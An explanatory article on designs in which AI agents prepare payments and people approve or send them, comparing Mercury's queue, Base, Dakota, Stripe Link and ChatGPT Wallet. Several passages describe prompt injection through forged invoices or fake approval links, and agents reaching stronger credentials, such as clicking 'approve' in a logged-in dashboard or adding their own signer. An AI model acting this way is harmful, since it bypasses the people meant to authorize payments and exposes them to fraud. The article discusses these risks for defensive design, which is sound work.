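# Human hand-off for payments prepared by AI agents

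## What is a human hand-off, and how does it differ from approval?

In a human hand-off, an AI agent prepares a payment and a person sends it. The agent may find the invoice, check it and fill in every field of the payment form. It then tells the person the payment is ready and stops, because it never holds the means to pay. In business banking, the agent may leave the payment in a queue for someone in the office to release. In consumer shopping, the agent fills the basket and the shopper takes over at the checkout.

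An AI agent is a system that carries out a task in several steps by calling software tools. A large language model reads the request, picks a tool (such as a mailbox search or a bank's programming interface), reads the result and picks the next tool. Visa's *The Rise of Agentic Commerce* (2025) describes the same loop of observing, deciding and acting, with a memory that carries facts from one step to the next.

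A standing order already pays the rent every month without a human click, but someone fixed the payee and amount beforehand, whereas an agent works them out itself. Davidovic and Tourpe (2026), in *How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments*, a note for the International Monetary Fund, call this a shift from "click-to-pay" to "decide-to-pay". They also point out that a language model can give different answers to the same prompt, and sometimes gives false ones that sound plausible. This is a problem for payment systems, which are supposed to behave the same way every time and whose transfers may be impossible to reverse.

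### The four steps of a payment

Suppose an office agent is working through the mailbox and finds a $2,480 invoice from the company that hosts the firm's website. The invoice is due in three days. Four steps must happen before the supplier receives the money.

Preparing a payment means getting it ready without moving any money. The agent finds the invoice, compares it with the contract or last month's bill, and enters the payee, account number, amount and date.

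Authorization is the decision, by someone entitled to make it, that this payment may go ahead. *A glossary of terms used in payments and settlement systems*, from the Committee on Payments and Market Infrastructures (CPMI), a standard-setting body of central banks, similarly defines it as the consent that a participant in a payment system, or a third party acting for that participant, gives to a transaction. Card companies also use the word for the card issuer's automatic yes or no to a charge, which comes after this decision.

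Execution is sending the payment order to the bank, card network or merchant. It may be a click on "send" in online banking, a card number submitted at a checkout, or a command from one program to another. Whoever executes the payment needs a credential, which is anything that lets its holder pay, such as a card number, an access token or a signing key.

Settlement is the discharge of the debt. Banks and card networks carry it out among themselves once they have the order. The CPMI describes final settlement as irrevocable, unconditional and occurring at a legally defined moment.

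A person who pays a bill online authorizes and executes the payment with the same click, so the two steps are easy to confuse. When an agent is involved, one party can authorize the payment and the other can execute it. The arrangements below differ mostly in whether the person or the agent does each step.

Davidovic and Tourpe propose three layers: the agent forms intentions and plans in the first, fixed rules authorize payments in the second, and conventional payment systems settle them in the third. They argue that letting a model make irreversible payments without controls is more dangerous than the model's guesswork itself. This is a good reason to keep agents out of settlement, but it leaves open whether the agent or a person should press "send" on the hosting invoice, because the rules in the second layer could be software that compares the payment with limits the firm set last month.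 For high-value or high-risk payments, they do want a human decision, though they add that waiting for one can disrupt a firm that has coordinated the timing of all its payments.

### Four ways to divide the work

| Arrangement | Who prepares | Who authorizes | Who executes | Who settles | When the person learns of the payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay and report | Agent | No one, for this particular payment | Agent | Banks or card network | After the money has gone |
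| Standing authority | Agent | Person, in advance, by setting limits | Agent | Banks or card network | Afterwards, unless the payment exceeds a limit |
| Approve-then-pay | Agent | Person, for this payment | Agent, with a limited credential | Banks or card network | Before the agent pays |
| Hand-off | Agent | Person, for this payment | Person | Banks or card network | Before sending it |

Take the hosting invoice through each of them.

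Under pay and report, the agent holds a token for the firm's bank account. It sends the $2,480 on the morning it finds the invoice and mentions the payment in its evening summary to the office manager. The supplier gets its money on time. If the invoice was a forgery, or a duplicate of one the firm had already paid, the manager finds out after the payment has gone through and can only ask for the money back.

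Under standing authority, the manager decides beforehand what the agent may pay. *Provable Authority* (2026), a proposed protocol for checking who may authorize what, gives the example of a firm whose agent may pay approved vendors up to $5,000 per payment and $25,000 a month. Within those limits, the agent can pay the hosting invoice without asking. An invoice for $5,200 would have to wait for a person to approve it. That approval wouldn't change the limits, so next month's invoice for $5,200 would have to wait too. Stripe's *Issuing for agents* describes payment cards for this arrangement, with limits that a business sets in advance on how much an agent may spend, where and how often.

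With approve-then-pay, the agent sends the manager a structured "spend request" for $2,480 at the hosting company. After the manager taps yes, the agent receives a card number that works for one purchase, types it into the supplier's payment page and reports back. Hill's *Giving agents the ability to pay* describes this pattern in Link, Stripe's consumer wallet. Vellum's *Agentic Payments*, the guide to a personal assistant that pays through Link, gives a limit of $500 per request, so the manager would have to approve five requests to cover this invoice.

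In the hand-off, the agent enters the same details, leaves the payment in a queue at the firm's bank and sends the manager a message. The manager opens the bank's own page, compares the entry with the invoice and sends the money. Mercury, which provides business accounts, has a queue like this, where an AI tool can create a payment request but cannot approve it. If the manager is away for three days and nobody else is allowed to send payments, the invoice goes unpaid.

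The hand-off takes a different form for shoppers. ChatGPT agent operates a web browser on its users' behalf, and OpenAI advises them to take control of the browser for sensitive inputs. A shopper who does this at a checkout types the card number and places the order.

### One name for two arrangements

Approve-then-pay and the hand-off feel similar to the person. A message arrives, they look at an amount and a payee, and no money moves until they press a button. Companies often describe both as "human in the loop". Meow, a business-banking provider, uses the phrase in *Which platforms let an AI agent review incoming bills* for agents that queue payments for a person to release. Lee's *Human-in-the-loop for AI payment agents* uses it for Stripe's wallet, where the agent pays once the person approves. Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns*, a guide for software developers, uses it for pauses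 after which the agent's program resumes, and gives financial approvals as a common case.

Visa's account of how agentic shopping will develop also mixes hand-off and approval. The second of its four stages, "AI Initiates", includes a mock-up in which a browser agent reaches the checkout and the shopper then types the card number in a private session the agent can't see. The same stage includes a purchase inside a chat window, where the shopper makes a final check and the merchant charges a card it already has on file. *Agentic commerce and the battleground for new payments infrastructure* (Munday, 2026), a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, summarizes this stage as agents that "make payments with user verification", which leaves out the hand-off.

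*Governing Agentic AI in FinTech* (2026) uses a scale for financial agents that runs from assisting, through recommending and acting with approval, to acting autonomously. In trading, an agent on the "recommend" level proposes trades, while an agent on the "act with approval" level submits orders after a person approves them. A payment hand-off seems closest to "recommend", except that the agent has also entered the payment details.

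You can usually tell the two arrangements apart by whether the agent still has to act after the person says yes and before the money moves. If it does, the arrangement is approval, and the agent needs a credential. If it doesn't, the arrangement is a hand-off. The wording on the button is a poor guide. Mercury calls the person's act an approval, but that act is enough to send the payment without any further step by the agent, so this is a hand-off.

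The credential matters because an agent that has a card number can still enter it on a look-alike site, or buy the wrong plan from the right supplier, after the user approves the payment. Hostile text on a web page may steer the agent into doing so, an attack known as prompt injection. Wallet providers can reduce these risks considerably. Hill notes that a Link credential can carry limits on amount, currency and merchant. The choice between approve-then-pay and a hand-off therefore probably matters little for a $40 purchase with a single-use card. It matters more for bank transfers, where a token may give access to the whole account.

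Some systems ask for approval without controlling the credential. Stripe's *Guardrails for money movement* walks developers through a customer-service agent that reads a refund request, compares it with the refund policy, asks a person for approval and then issues the refund with Stripe's tools. The agent has those tools in its catalog from the start, so only a pause in the program holds the refund back, and a fault could skip that pause. A well-built hand-off does not depend on the agent stopping when it should. According to Meow's *What Business Finance Tools Let an AI Agent Prepare Payments*, the access key for its middle permission level "structurally prevents" an agent from executing a payment alone. Meow is describing its own product, but this is the right property to look for. *Provable Compliance* (2026) specifies a similar limit. The credential an agent receives at the start of a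 session lets it review invoices and propose payments, but the system does not accept that credential as authority to pay.

The drawback of a hand-off is that the agent cannot finish the job. Vellum advertises its assistant as completing purchases "without stopping to hand a checkout page back to you", and it treats a hand-off as a fault. According to its troubleshooting list, if the assistant gives the user a checkout link, the wallet is not connected. That is a reasonable view for someone ordering printer paper.

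A hand-off also does not protect against bad preparation that the person fails to notice. If a fraudster sent the hosting invoice with a changed account number, the manager would lose the $2,480 whether they sent it from the bank's page or let the agent pay. The transfer is also no easier to undo when a person makes it. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes whether a person must approve an action, which depends on the system's design, from whether the action can be reversed, which depends on the action itself. The firm is responsible for its agent under any of the four arrangements because, according to Munday, those who deploy an agent retain legal responsibility for what it does.

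### Separation of duties

Offices divided payment work this way long before software could read an invoice. Under the principle of separation of duties, which banks call maker-checker, the person who prepares a payment may not also approve it. The University of Florida's *Separation of Duties Overview* says the aim is to prevent any one person from having sole control over a transaction from start to finish. It lists six jobs that ideally no single person combines: initiating the transaction, approving it, recording it, reconciling it, handling the asset and reviewing the reports. The purpose is to catch honest mistakes as well as theft. *Segregation of duties*, from New Zealand's Serious Fraud Office, concentrates on theft and lists fraudulent payments first among the risks of letting one employee do everything.

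In a human hand-off, the agent takes the preparer's role, like a clerk who writes out checks for someone else to sign. In approve-then-pay, the agent is more like a clerk who gets a signature on a request form, collects a check made out for that amount and takes it to the supplier.

Neither arrangement fully meets the old rules, however. Under guidance from UCLA, for example, the person who approves a purchase should not be able to obtain custody of checks. In a hand-off, the manager both approves the payment and holds the means to send it. In approve-then-pay, the agent that prepares the payment also holds the means to send it. A large firm can avoid this by having one person approve the payment and a treasurer send it, but a firm of four people mostly can't.

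In another of the Serious Fraud Office's examples, employees who create and maintain vendor records should not also process invoices. This applies fairly well to agents. An agent that can change a supplier's bank details and then prepare a payment to that supplier has both jobs. A manager who compared the payment with the firm's records would find that they matched, because the agent had altered the records.

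Atlantic Cape Community College's *Segregation of Duties* requires at least two individuals for the separate parts of any task, but it is less clear who counts as the second person when an agent prepares a payment. If a manager tells the agent to pay the hosting bill and then sends the payment it prepared, only one human has looked at it. The agent's check may well catch a slip, such as a transposed digit, but it offers little protection against a dishonest manager, who gives the agent its instructions and can change them.

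Firms don't always require a second person to approve a payment, even when a person prepared it. According to Mercury's *Enforcing separation of duties for per-payment approvals*, by default a team member who creates a payment can also approve it, which is quick for small teams. A firm that wants someone else to approve the payment has to switch that rule on. *Provable Compliance* describes a stricter rule for a file of bank transfers that needs two approvers. The system issues no credential for the payment until both people have approved the identical file, which it confirms by comparing a digital fingerprint of the contents.

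## How can an agent prepare a payment it cannot send?

The agent needs a credential that lets it prepare a payment but not send it, and a place to leave the payment until a person looks at it. Mercury's business accounts offer both. Mercury's developer guide, *Send Money*, describes two routes for starting a payment through its application programming interface (API). The direct route sends the money at once. The other route queues the payment in the dashboard, the website where the business's staff manage its account, until one of them approves it.

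### Mercury's two routes

| | Direct route | Queue |
|---|---|---|
| Name in the API | createTransaction | requestSendMoney |
| What Mercury does with the payment | Submits it immediately | Holds it in the dashboard |
| Who must approve | Nobody | A user with permission to send money who did not create the access token |
| Network addresses it accepts | Only those the firm has listed | Any |
| Payment methods | ACH (the ordinary US bank transfer), check, domestic wire, real-time payment | The same, plus international wire |

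The direct route skips the organization's approval rules. If a firm requires two people to approve anything above $1,000, a program on the direct route can still send $2,480 without either of them knowing. Mercury's *Send money to a recipient*, the reference page for this route, says less precisely that a payment "may require approval". But the guide explicitly states that the rules don't run, so a firm shouldn't rely on them.

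Mercury accepts direct payments only from numeric internet (IP) addresses that the firm has listed in advance. Mercury's *API Token Security Policies* explains that this stops a thief from using a leaked or stolen token on another machine. On the queue, a thief with the token could only add a payment for a manager to review, so Mercury treats the manager's approval as the control and doesn't require a listed address. This also suits firms whose software runs on cloud services without a fixed address.

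However, the address list doesn't stop an agent that goes wrong. An agent fooled by a forged invoice still sends its request from the firm's own server, which is on the list. Both routes offer real-time payments on eligible accounts. These settle in seconds, and Mercury warns that the sender generally can't cancel or reverse them. The maximum is $10 million per payment.

Mercury also has stricter rules about who can approve payments in the queue than in the dashboard. Nobody can approve a payment that came in through a token they created, even if the firm's approval rules name them or the firm has turned off separation of duties. If the office manager creates the agent's token, they can't release the hosting payment, so somebody else should create the token.

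A firm with only one user allowed to send money can't use the queue. Mercury advises such firms to add a teammate or to send domestic payments by the direct route. The direct route is a poor substitute for an owner who wanted a hand-off, because it removes the person. It would be safer for the agent to write out the payment details and the owner to enter them in the dashboard.

### The hosting invoice in the queue

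Someone has to create a token for the agent before it can start. Mercury has read-only, read-and-write and custom tokens. A custom token carries only the permissions ("scopes") that its creator picks. The agent should get a custom token that can look up accounts and saved payees and queue payments.

The agent reads the $2,480 invoice, compares it with last month's bill, and looks up the firm's account and the hosting company's saved record. It then fills in the fields listed in Mercury's *Request to send money*. The invoice number here is made up.

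| Field | What the agent enters |
|---|---|
| Account | The ID of the firm's Mercury account |
| Recipient | The ID of the hosting company's saved record |
| Amount | 2480.00, in US dollars |
| Payment method | ACH |
| Idempotency key | "hosting-invoice-0417" |
| Note (optional) | "Invoice 0417, due in three days, same amount as last month" |
| External memo (optional) | "Invoice 0417" |
| Purpose | Nothing for ACH; for a domestic wire, the category "Vendor" and the company's name |

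Mercury takes the supplier's bank account number from the saved record, not from the request, so the agent can't mistype it, but any error in the record carries over into the payment. The request has no field for a due date or for the invoice itself, which is why the note matters.

Mercury returns a request ID and sets the payment's status to "pendingApproval". The agent then messages the manager and stops. The manager opens the dashboard, compares the entry with the invoice and approves the payment, which executes it. After that, the agent only has to check the outcome.

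While a queued request waits for approval, Mercury doesn't notify programs about it, so the agent has to check its status. Once someone approves the request, it becomes a transaction, and Mercury can notify the agent of that and of later changes. A transaction normally moves from "pending" to "sent" but can also end as cancelled, failed, reversed or blocked, so an agent that reports "paid" as soon as it sees "approved" may be wrong. An ACH transfer can take a business day or more to arrive, so the payment may be late if the manager waits until the due date to approve it.

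### Base: the agent supplies a link

Base is a blockchain network launched by the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. It gives agents tools for sending and swapping digital currency through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting AI models to outside software. According to Base's instructions for agents, a call to the sending tool returns a link and a request ID without moving funds. The agent shows the link to the user, who opens it and approves the payment in their wallet, Base Account. The agent then checks the request's status. Base lists reporting success before this check as a common mistake.

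The user executes the payment, and the agent's only remaining step is to look up the result, so this is a hand-off too.

A Mercury user can reach the approval page through the dashboard without the agent's help, whereas a Base user follows a link that the agent provides. Base tells agents to label the link "Approve Transaction" rather than display the raw web address, and agents running in a command-line program should also open it in the user's browser automatically. This saves some copying and pasting, but an agent manipulated by hostile text could put the same label on a link to a fake page. A careful user would check the address in the browser before approving the payment.

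The hand-off may not be permanent. Base says it may add other modes later, and it tells agents to follow a future tool's description if that tool skips the approval step. Anyone who relies on the approval step should therefore check it again after an update.

### Dakota: a draft that someone else must sign

Dakota runs a payments platform for stablecoins, digital tokens that track a currency such as the dollar. Its agent, still in early access, starts by drafting a proposal. A user could attach the hosting invoice and ask for a payment, and the agent would return a summary and a series of actions: create the payee, create a mandate, schedule the payment. Dakota has not yet carried out any of these actions, and the user can ask for changes or drop the idea.

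If the user accepts, their application sends the proposal back unchanged. Dakota then creates the payee, the scheduled payment and the mandate, and undoes all of it if any part fails. The mandate remains pending until a recognized signer signs it, and the agent's own key doesn't count. If the signer uses a passkey (a login key stored on a personal device), the signature must come from a real sign-in with the user present.

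Once the person signs the mandate, Dakota's software checks the payment against the mandate's limits on the scheduled date and sends it without further action from anyone. This is no longer a pure hand-off, because software sends the payment. Dakota stresses that the agent has no spending authority of its own, which is a real safeguard but doesn't make the person the sender. For a single invoice, the design is close to approve-then-pay, with the platform making the payment. Dakota's own example is a monthly payment of 10 USDC, a dollar stablecoin, to someone called Alice. One signature covers the whole series, which makes it a standing authority.

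The design does help a manager who is about to go away for three days, because they can sign today for a payment on Thursday. Dakota repeats its checks on the day, and the payment fails if the mandate has expired or the agent has been revoked. If a check can't run then, Dakota holds the payment and tries again later, so the payment may go out late.

| Design | The agent's last step before the money moves | What the person does | Who or what executes |
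|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury, direct route | Sends the payment | Nothing | Agent |
| Mercury, queue | Queues the payment | Approves it in the dashboard | Person |
| Base | Shows a link | Approves it in Base Account | Person |
| Dakota | Drafts a proposal | Signs a mandate | Dakota's software, on the scheduled date |

### Why not just tell the agent not to pay?

A firm could instead give its agent a read-and-write token with the instruction "prepare payments, but never send them". The agent would probably comply most of the time, but according to Mercury's *Getting Started*, this kind of token can start payments without an administrator's approval.

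But the instruction is only text, and the model reads it alongside the invoice, the supplier's emails and anything else in the mailbox. A forged invoice may contain a line designed to override the instruction. The instruction can also fail without an attacker. Suppose the manager writes "make sure the hosting bill gets paid today" and then goes into a meeting. The agent now has two conflicting instructions and a tool that can carry out the more recent one.

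Mercury's server rejects any direct payment attempted with a queue-only token, regardless of what the model has read or concluded. The firm can confirm this by trying a direct payment in Mercury's test environment with a token that has the same permissions. Testing an instruction not to send payments is less informative, because a model that obeys it today may respond differently to the same prompt tomorrow.

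Mercury recommends choosing the fewest scopes that the work requires. Nobody can edit a custom token's scopes afterwards, so giving the agent more power means creating a new token, which is harder to do by accident. Mercury also lowers a token's permissions if they go unused for 45 days, but that is too slow to protect a firm that has just given its agent the wrong token. It deletes tokens that go unused for 45 days, so an agent that only pays quarterly bills would need a new one each time unless it connected occasionally to keep the token active.

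Instructions are still useful for rules that permissions can't express. A permission can limit the agent to queueing payments, but the agent still needs an instruction to leave a disputed invoice alone. The permission also doesn't stop a confused agent from queueing forty plausible payments, which would leave only the manager to catch the mistakes.

### What can still go wrong

Limiting the agent's token does little to protect payments if the agent can reach a stronger credential. A developer may have left a read-and-write token in a settings file on the same server. An agent that operates a web browser may find the manager still logged in to the dashboard, where it could click "approve" itself. With Dakota, the credential to guard is the full-access key that an application uses to set up agents. Dakota plans to require signatures from the customer's own keys for every change to the group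 of recognized signers, but for now this requirement is off by default. Until a customer has it on, a program with the full-access key may be able to add its own signer and approve its own draft. The firm therefore has to check everything the agent can reach, including files and browser sessions.

The agent's custom token should leave out permission to manage recipients, which Mercury's read-and-write tokens include, so that the agent cannot change a supplier's bank details. Mercury can also invite suppliers to enter their own bank details, which avoids typing errors. However, this does not prevent fraud if the invitation goes to an email address that the agent copied from a forged invoice.

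A draft payment can go out of date before anyone approves it. The hosting payment may wait in the queue for days, and the supplier may issue a credit or a colleague may pay the bill by card during that time. Mercury checks for duplicates when the agent creates the request, but not again when the manager approves it. Dakota checks the payment against the mandate's limits on the payment date, but that wouldn't reveal that the firm no longer owes the money. The agent could look at the invoice again shortly before the manager does, or the note could at least give the date of the last check.

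Suppose the agent sends Mercury a request to queue the hosting payment, and the connection drops before Mercury replies. The agent can't tell whether the request arrived. If it gives up, the bill may go unpaid. If it tries again, the manager may find two identical payments of $2,480 in the queue and approve both.

An idempotency key, a unique label that the agent attaches to the request, solves this problem. If a second request arrives with the same label, the bank treats it as a repeat of the first. On the direct route, Mercury answers a repeat with error code 409 ("conflict") and the details of the original payment, and doesn't create another one. The queue also requires a key.

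The key only works if the second attempt uses the same one. Mercury recommends that a program save the key in its own database before sending the request and record the attempt afterwards. If the program crashes in between, it can find the unfinished entry and retry safely. A language model that writes each request from scratch may generate a new key the second time, and the bank will then treat the retry as a new payment. It is better for ordinary code to build the key from facts that don't change, such as the supplier and the invoice number. Mercury's example key, "Recipient A January", prevents an accidental second payment in January. It would also block payment of a second, legitimate invoice that month, so the invoice number is the safer choice.

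Mercury also blocks a payment if the same account has sent the same amount to the same recipient by the same method in the past 24 hours, even under a different key. But a retry after 24 hours gets through, and the agent can switch the check off with a field in the payment request. The rule refers to money the account has "sent", so it isn't clear whether it would catch two requests that are both still waiting for approval.

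### Companies that block agents

Some companies block outside agents that try to log in or buy something on a customer's behalf. By mid-November 2026, *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’* (Constantin, 2026) listed United Airlines, Amazon, the brokerage Charles Schwab and JPMorgan Chase as companies that do this. Someone who wants to use an outside agent for payments at these companies is mostly limited to a hand-off.

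The banks mainly object to agents that log in with a customer's password. JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said in October that letting in any outside agent was "just too risky for clients and for JPMorgan" (Hong, 2026, *‘You don’t want rogue agents’*). A spokesperson said the bank turns away agents that obtain customers' credentials but supports data sharing that customers authorize through open banking providers, which pass on account data without the password. The block JPMorgan has described covers retail customers. Citigroup and Bank of America have similar limits (Cohen, 2026, *Schwab CEO says firm is blocking rogue AI agents from client accounts*). Bank of America has also told customers never to share their user IDs and passwords with agents (Smalley, 2026, *United to block customers from using AI agents, citing cyber threats*).

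Schwab blocks such logins too, and its chief executive, Rick Wurster, said it might see one agent try 30 to 50 times a week. Schwab does let AI models connect through a channel it controls, and some clients trade that way. The models may not move money because, in Wurster's view, "there is too much risk there to the client and to the firm". Cohen contrasts this with Robinhood, a rival brokerage, which announced in May that customers could connect agents to trade shares and make card purchases without approving each one. The German bank Scalable Capital is closer to Schwab. Its customers can use outside assistants but must approve every trade, and Hong reports that the assistants can't make payments or withdraw money.

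An agent with the customer's login can do nearly everything the customer can, so the concern about passwords is sound. A channel with limited permissions addresses much of that concern. Hong's report also mentions a criminal campaign in which three AI agents allegedly broke into at least 27 organizations and took more than 600,000 card records. The campaign is a good reason for banks to improve their defenses, but it is weaker evidence against a customer's own assistant because those agents were working for thieves.

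United (2026) announced its restrictions on November 11, citing the same concern about shared credentials and adding that agents might make unintended purchases, change accounts or spend frequent-flyer miles. It also said that automated actions could break federal aviation rules, because a human has to confirm at check-in that the bags contain no banned items. That rule doesn't explain why agents shouldn't buy tickets. Vasile (2026), in *United Bans AI Agents From Booking Flights For Customers*, described the move as the first by a US airline.

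Amazon blocked Muse, Meta's personal agent, in September, citing security, privacy and transparency. Bishop (2026), in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*, described the block as part of a wider fight over who controls the customer relationship. Amazon also plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026). Commercial motives may play a part at the banks too. Schwab has its own AI assistant, and its shares fell more than 6% in one session on fears about Muse.

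Amazon has had less success in court. In August, a federal appeals court lifted a preliminary order that had kept the AI company Perplexity's agent from buying on Amazon for its users. Law360's *9th Circ. Vacates Amazon's Block On Perplexity AI Bot* reported that the court thought Amazon unlikely to win its claim under computer hacking laws. The court reasoned that the user, not Perplexity, accesses the site (Rijo, 2026, *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*). MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported that the court left that ruling in place in September. Amazon blocked Muse by technical means later that month, so the ruling doesn't seem to guarantee agents access.

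According to Constantin, OpenAI warns that websites may accidentally block agents and that fraud systems can flag an agent's legitimate purchase as made with a stolen card.

If a company keeps agents out of the account, the hand-off has to start earlier than it does at Mercury, because the agent has no queue to use and may not be able to fill a basket. United's restrictions also cover bookings through travel agencies and fare-comparison sites, so an agent can't prepare the booking there either. It can still research the trip and give the traveler a flight number and date, but the traveler has to fill in the booking and pay for it.

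## What happens when a person approves and the agent then pays?

In approve-then-pay, the person's approval gives the agent a limited means to pay, and the agent completes the purchase on its own. Stripe documents this process in detail for its consumer wallet, Link. Its developer guide, *Enable agents to spend*, uses the example of an agent buying a $35 book, *Working in Public*, from the publisher Stripe Press.

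### Buying a $35 book through Link

The customer first connects the agent to their Link account and sets up a passkey. The agent can then ask for money, but it doesn't get a card. Each purchase follows the same steps.

1. The agent looks at how the seller takes payment. An ordinary card form needs a one-time card number, which is Link's default. Some sellers accept a digital token instead.
2. The agent creates a spend request. It gives the amount in cents (3500), the seller's name and web address, and a description of at least 100 characters, which the agent writes itself. It can also list the items, tax and shipping. Link returns an ID, the status "pending approval" and the address of a page where the customer can answer.
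3. Link sends a push notification to the customer, who opens the request in the app or on the website and approves or declines it.
4. The agent keeps checking the status. Link tells agents not to go on to payment while the request is still pending.
5. If the customer approves, Link reserves $35 on their card or account and gives the agent a one-time card number with a security code, expiry date and billing address.
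6. The agent enters these in the seller's checkout form and places the order.

Link requires the customer to approve with a fingerprint, a face scan or a passkey, which is meant to ensure that only a human can approve. It doesn't accept a password, so an agent that has the customer's password can't use it to approve its own request.

Stripe advises developers to have the tool write the card details to a file rather than print them in its output. Printed details could stay in the model's transcript and the application's logs long after the purchase.

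The customer has 30 minutes to answer, but the agent may stop checking sooner. Stripe's sample command checks every two seconds, up to 300 times, for a total of 10 minutes. If the customer approves after 20 minutes, the card is ready but the agent may no longer be checking. Link's help page gives the deadline as 30 minutes in one answer and 10 in another. The shorter figure may come from this checking limit, but a customer can't know that.

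### The ten statuses

| Status | What has happened | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| Created | The request exists, but the agent hasn't asked for approval | Ask when ready |
| Pending approval | The customer hasn't answered yet | Keep checking |
| Requires action | The card or the account needs attention | Follow the instructions that come with the status |
| Approved | The customer said yes, and the credential is ready | Collect it and pay |
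| Submitted | The payment is in progress | Nothing |
| Succeeded | The payment went through | Nothing |
| Failed | The payment failed, and the request is closed | Read the reason before trying again |
| Denied | The customer said no | Tell the customer, and don't retry under this request |
| Expired | The customer didn't answer, or the agent didn't use the credential in time | Create a new request if the customer still wants the item |
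| Canceled | Someone canceled the request before it was complete | Create a new request if the customer still wants the item |

An approved payment may still not go through. Link warns customers that approval does not guarantee that the agent received the credential or that the merchant created an order. It tells them to check their Link activity and the merchant's order history, and to contact support before approving another request for the same purchase. A second request with a new idempotency key could lead to a second order.

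"Expired" can mean that the customer never answered, or that they approved the purchase and the agent never used the card. Anyone reading the record needs the time of the approval to tell which happened.

"Requires action" can mean that the card issuer requires a 3D Secure check, in which the cardholder confirms an online purchase with the bank. Once the customer has done so, the same request continues. Most other problems, such as a declined card or an identity check by Link, need a new request and therefore a new approval. The agent can avoid some of these by first looking up the customer's spending limits and whether Link requires an identity check.

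### When the total rises

Some checkouts show the shipping cost only after the customer has entered a card number. Suppose a customer approves a $35 payment to Stripe Press, which then adds $6 for shipping. The agent can't pay the $41 total without asking the customer again.

The agent changes the request to the new total of $41, not the $6 difference, and asks for approval again. If the customer agrees, Link raises the limit on the card. This works only if the agent hasn't yet used the card successfully, and Stripe doesn't guarantee it even then. If the increase fails, the card keeps its $35 limit, and the agent can cancel the request and start over.

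An agent could avoid the second interruption by requesting a larger amount at the start. Link describes the amount in a request as a maximum, and the final charge can be lower. But an agent approved for $50 to buy a $35 book can spend up to $50, so the limit is too loose if the agent's estimate is too high. It would be better for the agent to get the full price first where the shop allows it, and list any estimated shipping separately so that the customer can see it.

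### Why silence must count as a refusal

A Link request expires if the customer doesn't answer in time, and Link charges nothing. This is the right default, because silence doesn't show whether the customer wants the payment. They may be asleep, or they may have seen the request and put off answering because something looked odd. If silence counted as consent, a faulty or hijacked agent could get payments through by sending requests while the customer is asleep.

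Wrongly holding a payment is also usually less harmful than wrongly sending one. A customer who misses the request can buy the book tomorrow, but may never recover money sent to a fraudster. However, a fare can go up within half an hour, and a late payment can bring a penalty. If a delay would be expensive and the payment is predictable, the customer can give permission in advance, within limits, so that the agent acts on the customer's decision rather than on silence.

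Neither a refusal nor a missed deadline releases any money, but the agent should respond to them differently. After a missed deadline, the agent can reasonably ask whether the customer still wants the book. After a refusal, it should wait until the customer brings it up again. Stripe's rules are looser and let an agent follow a refusal with a new request. A customer who gets the same request five times may approve it just to stop the requests.

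### Reminders and a second approver

Thirty minutes is enough for a shopper who has just asked for a book, but too short when an agent finishes its work overnight. Stripe lets the agent create a request without asking for approval yet, and the 30 minutes start only when it asks. The agent can therefore prepare the purchase at night and ask for approval in the morning.

Stripe's guide doesn't describe an automatic reminder, but the agent has the address of the approval page and can post it in the chat again, for example after 15 minutes. The reminder should lead to the original request. If the agent creates a new request each time, the customer may see two requests for one book. Link warns that repeated retries can produce duplicate or stuck requests.

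The guide doesn't provide for a second approver either, which makes sense for a wallet with one owner. A firm is more likely to need one. If the office manager doesn't respond to a request to pay the $2,480 hosting invoice, which is due in three days, the firm's system could remind the manager after four hours and pass the request to the treasurer the next morning. That would leave two days for the payment to arrive.

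The firm should name the treasurer as the manager's deputy beforehand, so that the agent can't choose whoever is most likely to agree. The request should go to the treasurer only if the manager hasn't answered. If the manager has refused, the treasurer shouldn't receive it as though nobody had reviewed it. The first answer should close the request for both, because otherwise each might release a payment. If neither answers, the request should expire like any other unanswered request.

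### ChatGPT Wallet

OpenAI launched a similar wallet, ChatGPT Wallet, on November 13, 2026. It works with OpenAI's "dots" agents and is initially open to adult ChatGPT Pro subscribers in the US with eligible US-issued cards. OpenAI built it with American Express, Mastercard and Visa.

The user first saves a card in the wallet. For every purchase, a review screen shows the items, the total and the card to be charged. If everything looks right, the user approves with Face ID, a fingerprint or a similar check. The card network creates a token only after this approval. The token is a stand-in card number with its own expiry date and security code. The agent pays with the token, and the charge goes to the real card, whose number neither the agent nor the merchant sees. According to Constantin, each approval also creates a record of what the user allowed the agent to buy.

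OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) describes ChatGPT Wallet as the first wallet that hides card details from agents, requires a security check for every purchase and also keeps the card's rewards and protections for eligible disputes. Link already offered the first two features, so only keeping the rewards and dispute protections could be new.

The merchant also has to accept the agent. Retailers that set up defenses to stop automated checkouts now have to tell wanted bots from unwanted ones (Pogorelec, 2026, *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number*). OpenAI asks them to recognize Web Bot Auth, a method for verifying signed requests from bots.

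OpenAI had dropped an earlier feature, Instant Checkout, which let shoppers pay merchants inside ChatGPT. In March, OpenAI's *Powering Product Discovery in ChatGPT* (2026) said that the feature wasn't flexible enough and that merchants would use their own checkouts. Sales had also been weak, according to Modern Retail's *What went wrong with ChatGPT’s Instant Checkout* (2026), and Walmart's conversion rate was three times lower with Instant Checkout than when shoppers clicked through to its site.

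### What the approval controls

Once the agent has the credential, the person's approval restricts the agent only through the credential's built-in limits. A Link card works for one purchase, up to the approved amount and for a limited time. In Stripe's sample data, the card expires twelve hours after the agent creates the request. As Hill explained, Link can also restrict the credential to a currency and a merchant.

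None of these limits covers which items the agent buys. Link tells customers that they approve only the amount and are responsible for whatever the agent buys, even if it accidentally buys a different product from the one it first showed them. So if the agent orders the wrong book from Stripe Press, or sends the right one to an old address, it is still within the approval as long as the total is no more than $35.

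This would surprise many customers, because the request they approved named the book. Stripe's announcement about Meta's agent Muse also describes the one-time card as "scoped to the approved purchase", which sounds as if the card could pay for nothing else. If the product is wrong, Link sends the customer to the company that runs the agent, or to the merchant for a return. Link's own support team handles duplicate charges and charges above the approved amount.

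A customer who changes their mind after approving can also disconnect the agent in the Link app, which cancels its open requests and any cards it has already received. This is safer than telling the agent to stop, because the agent may pay before it reads the message.

### Do agents respect the decision?

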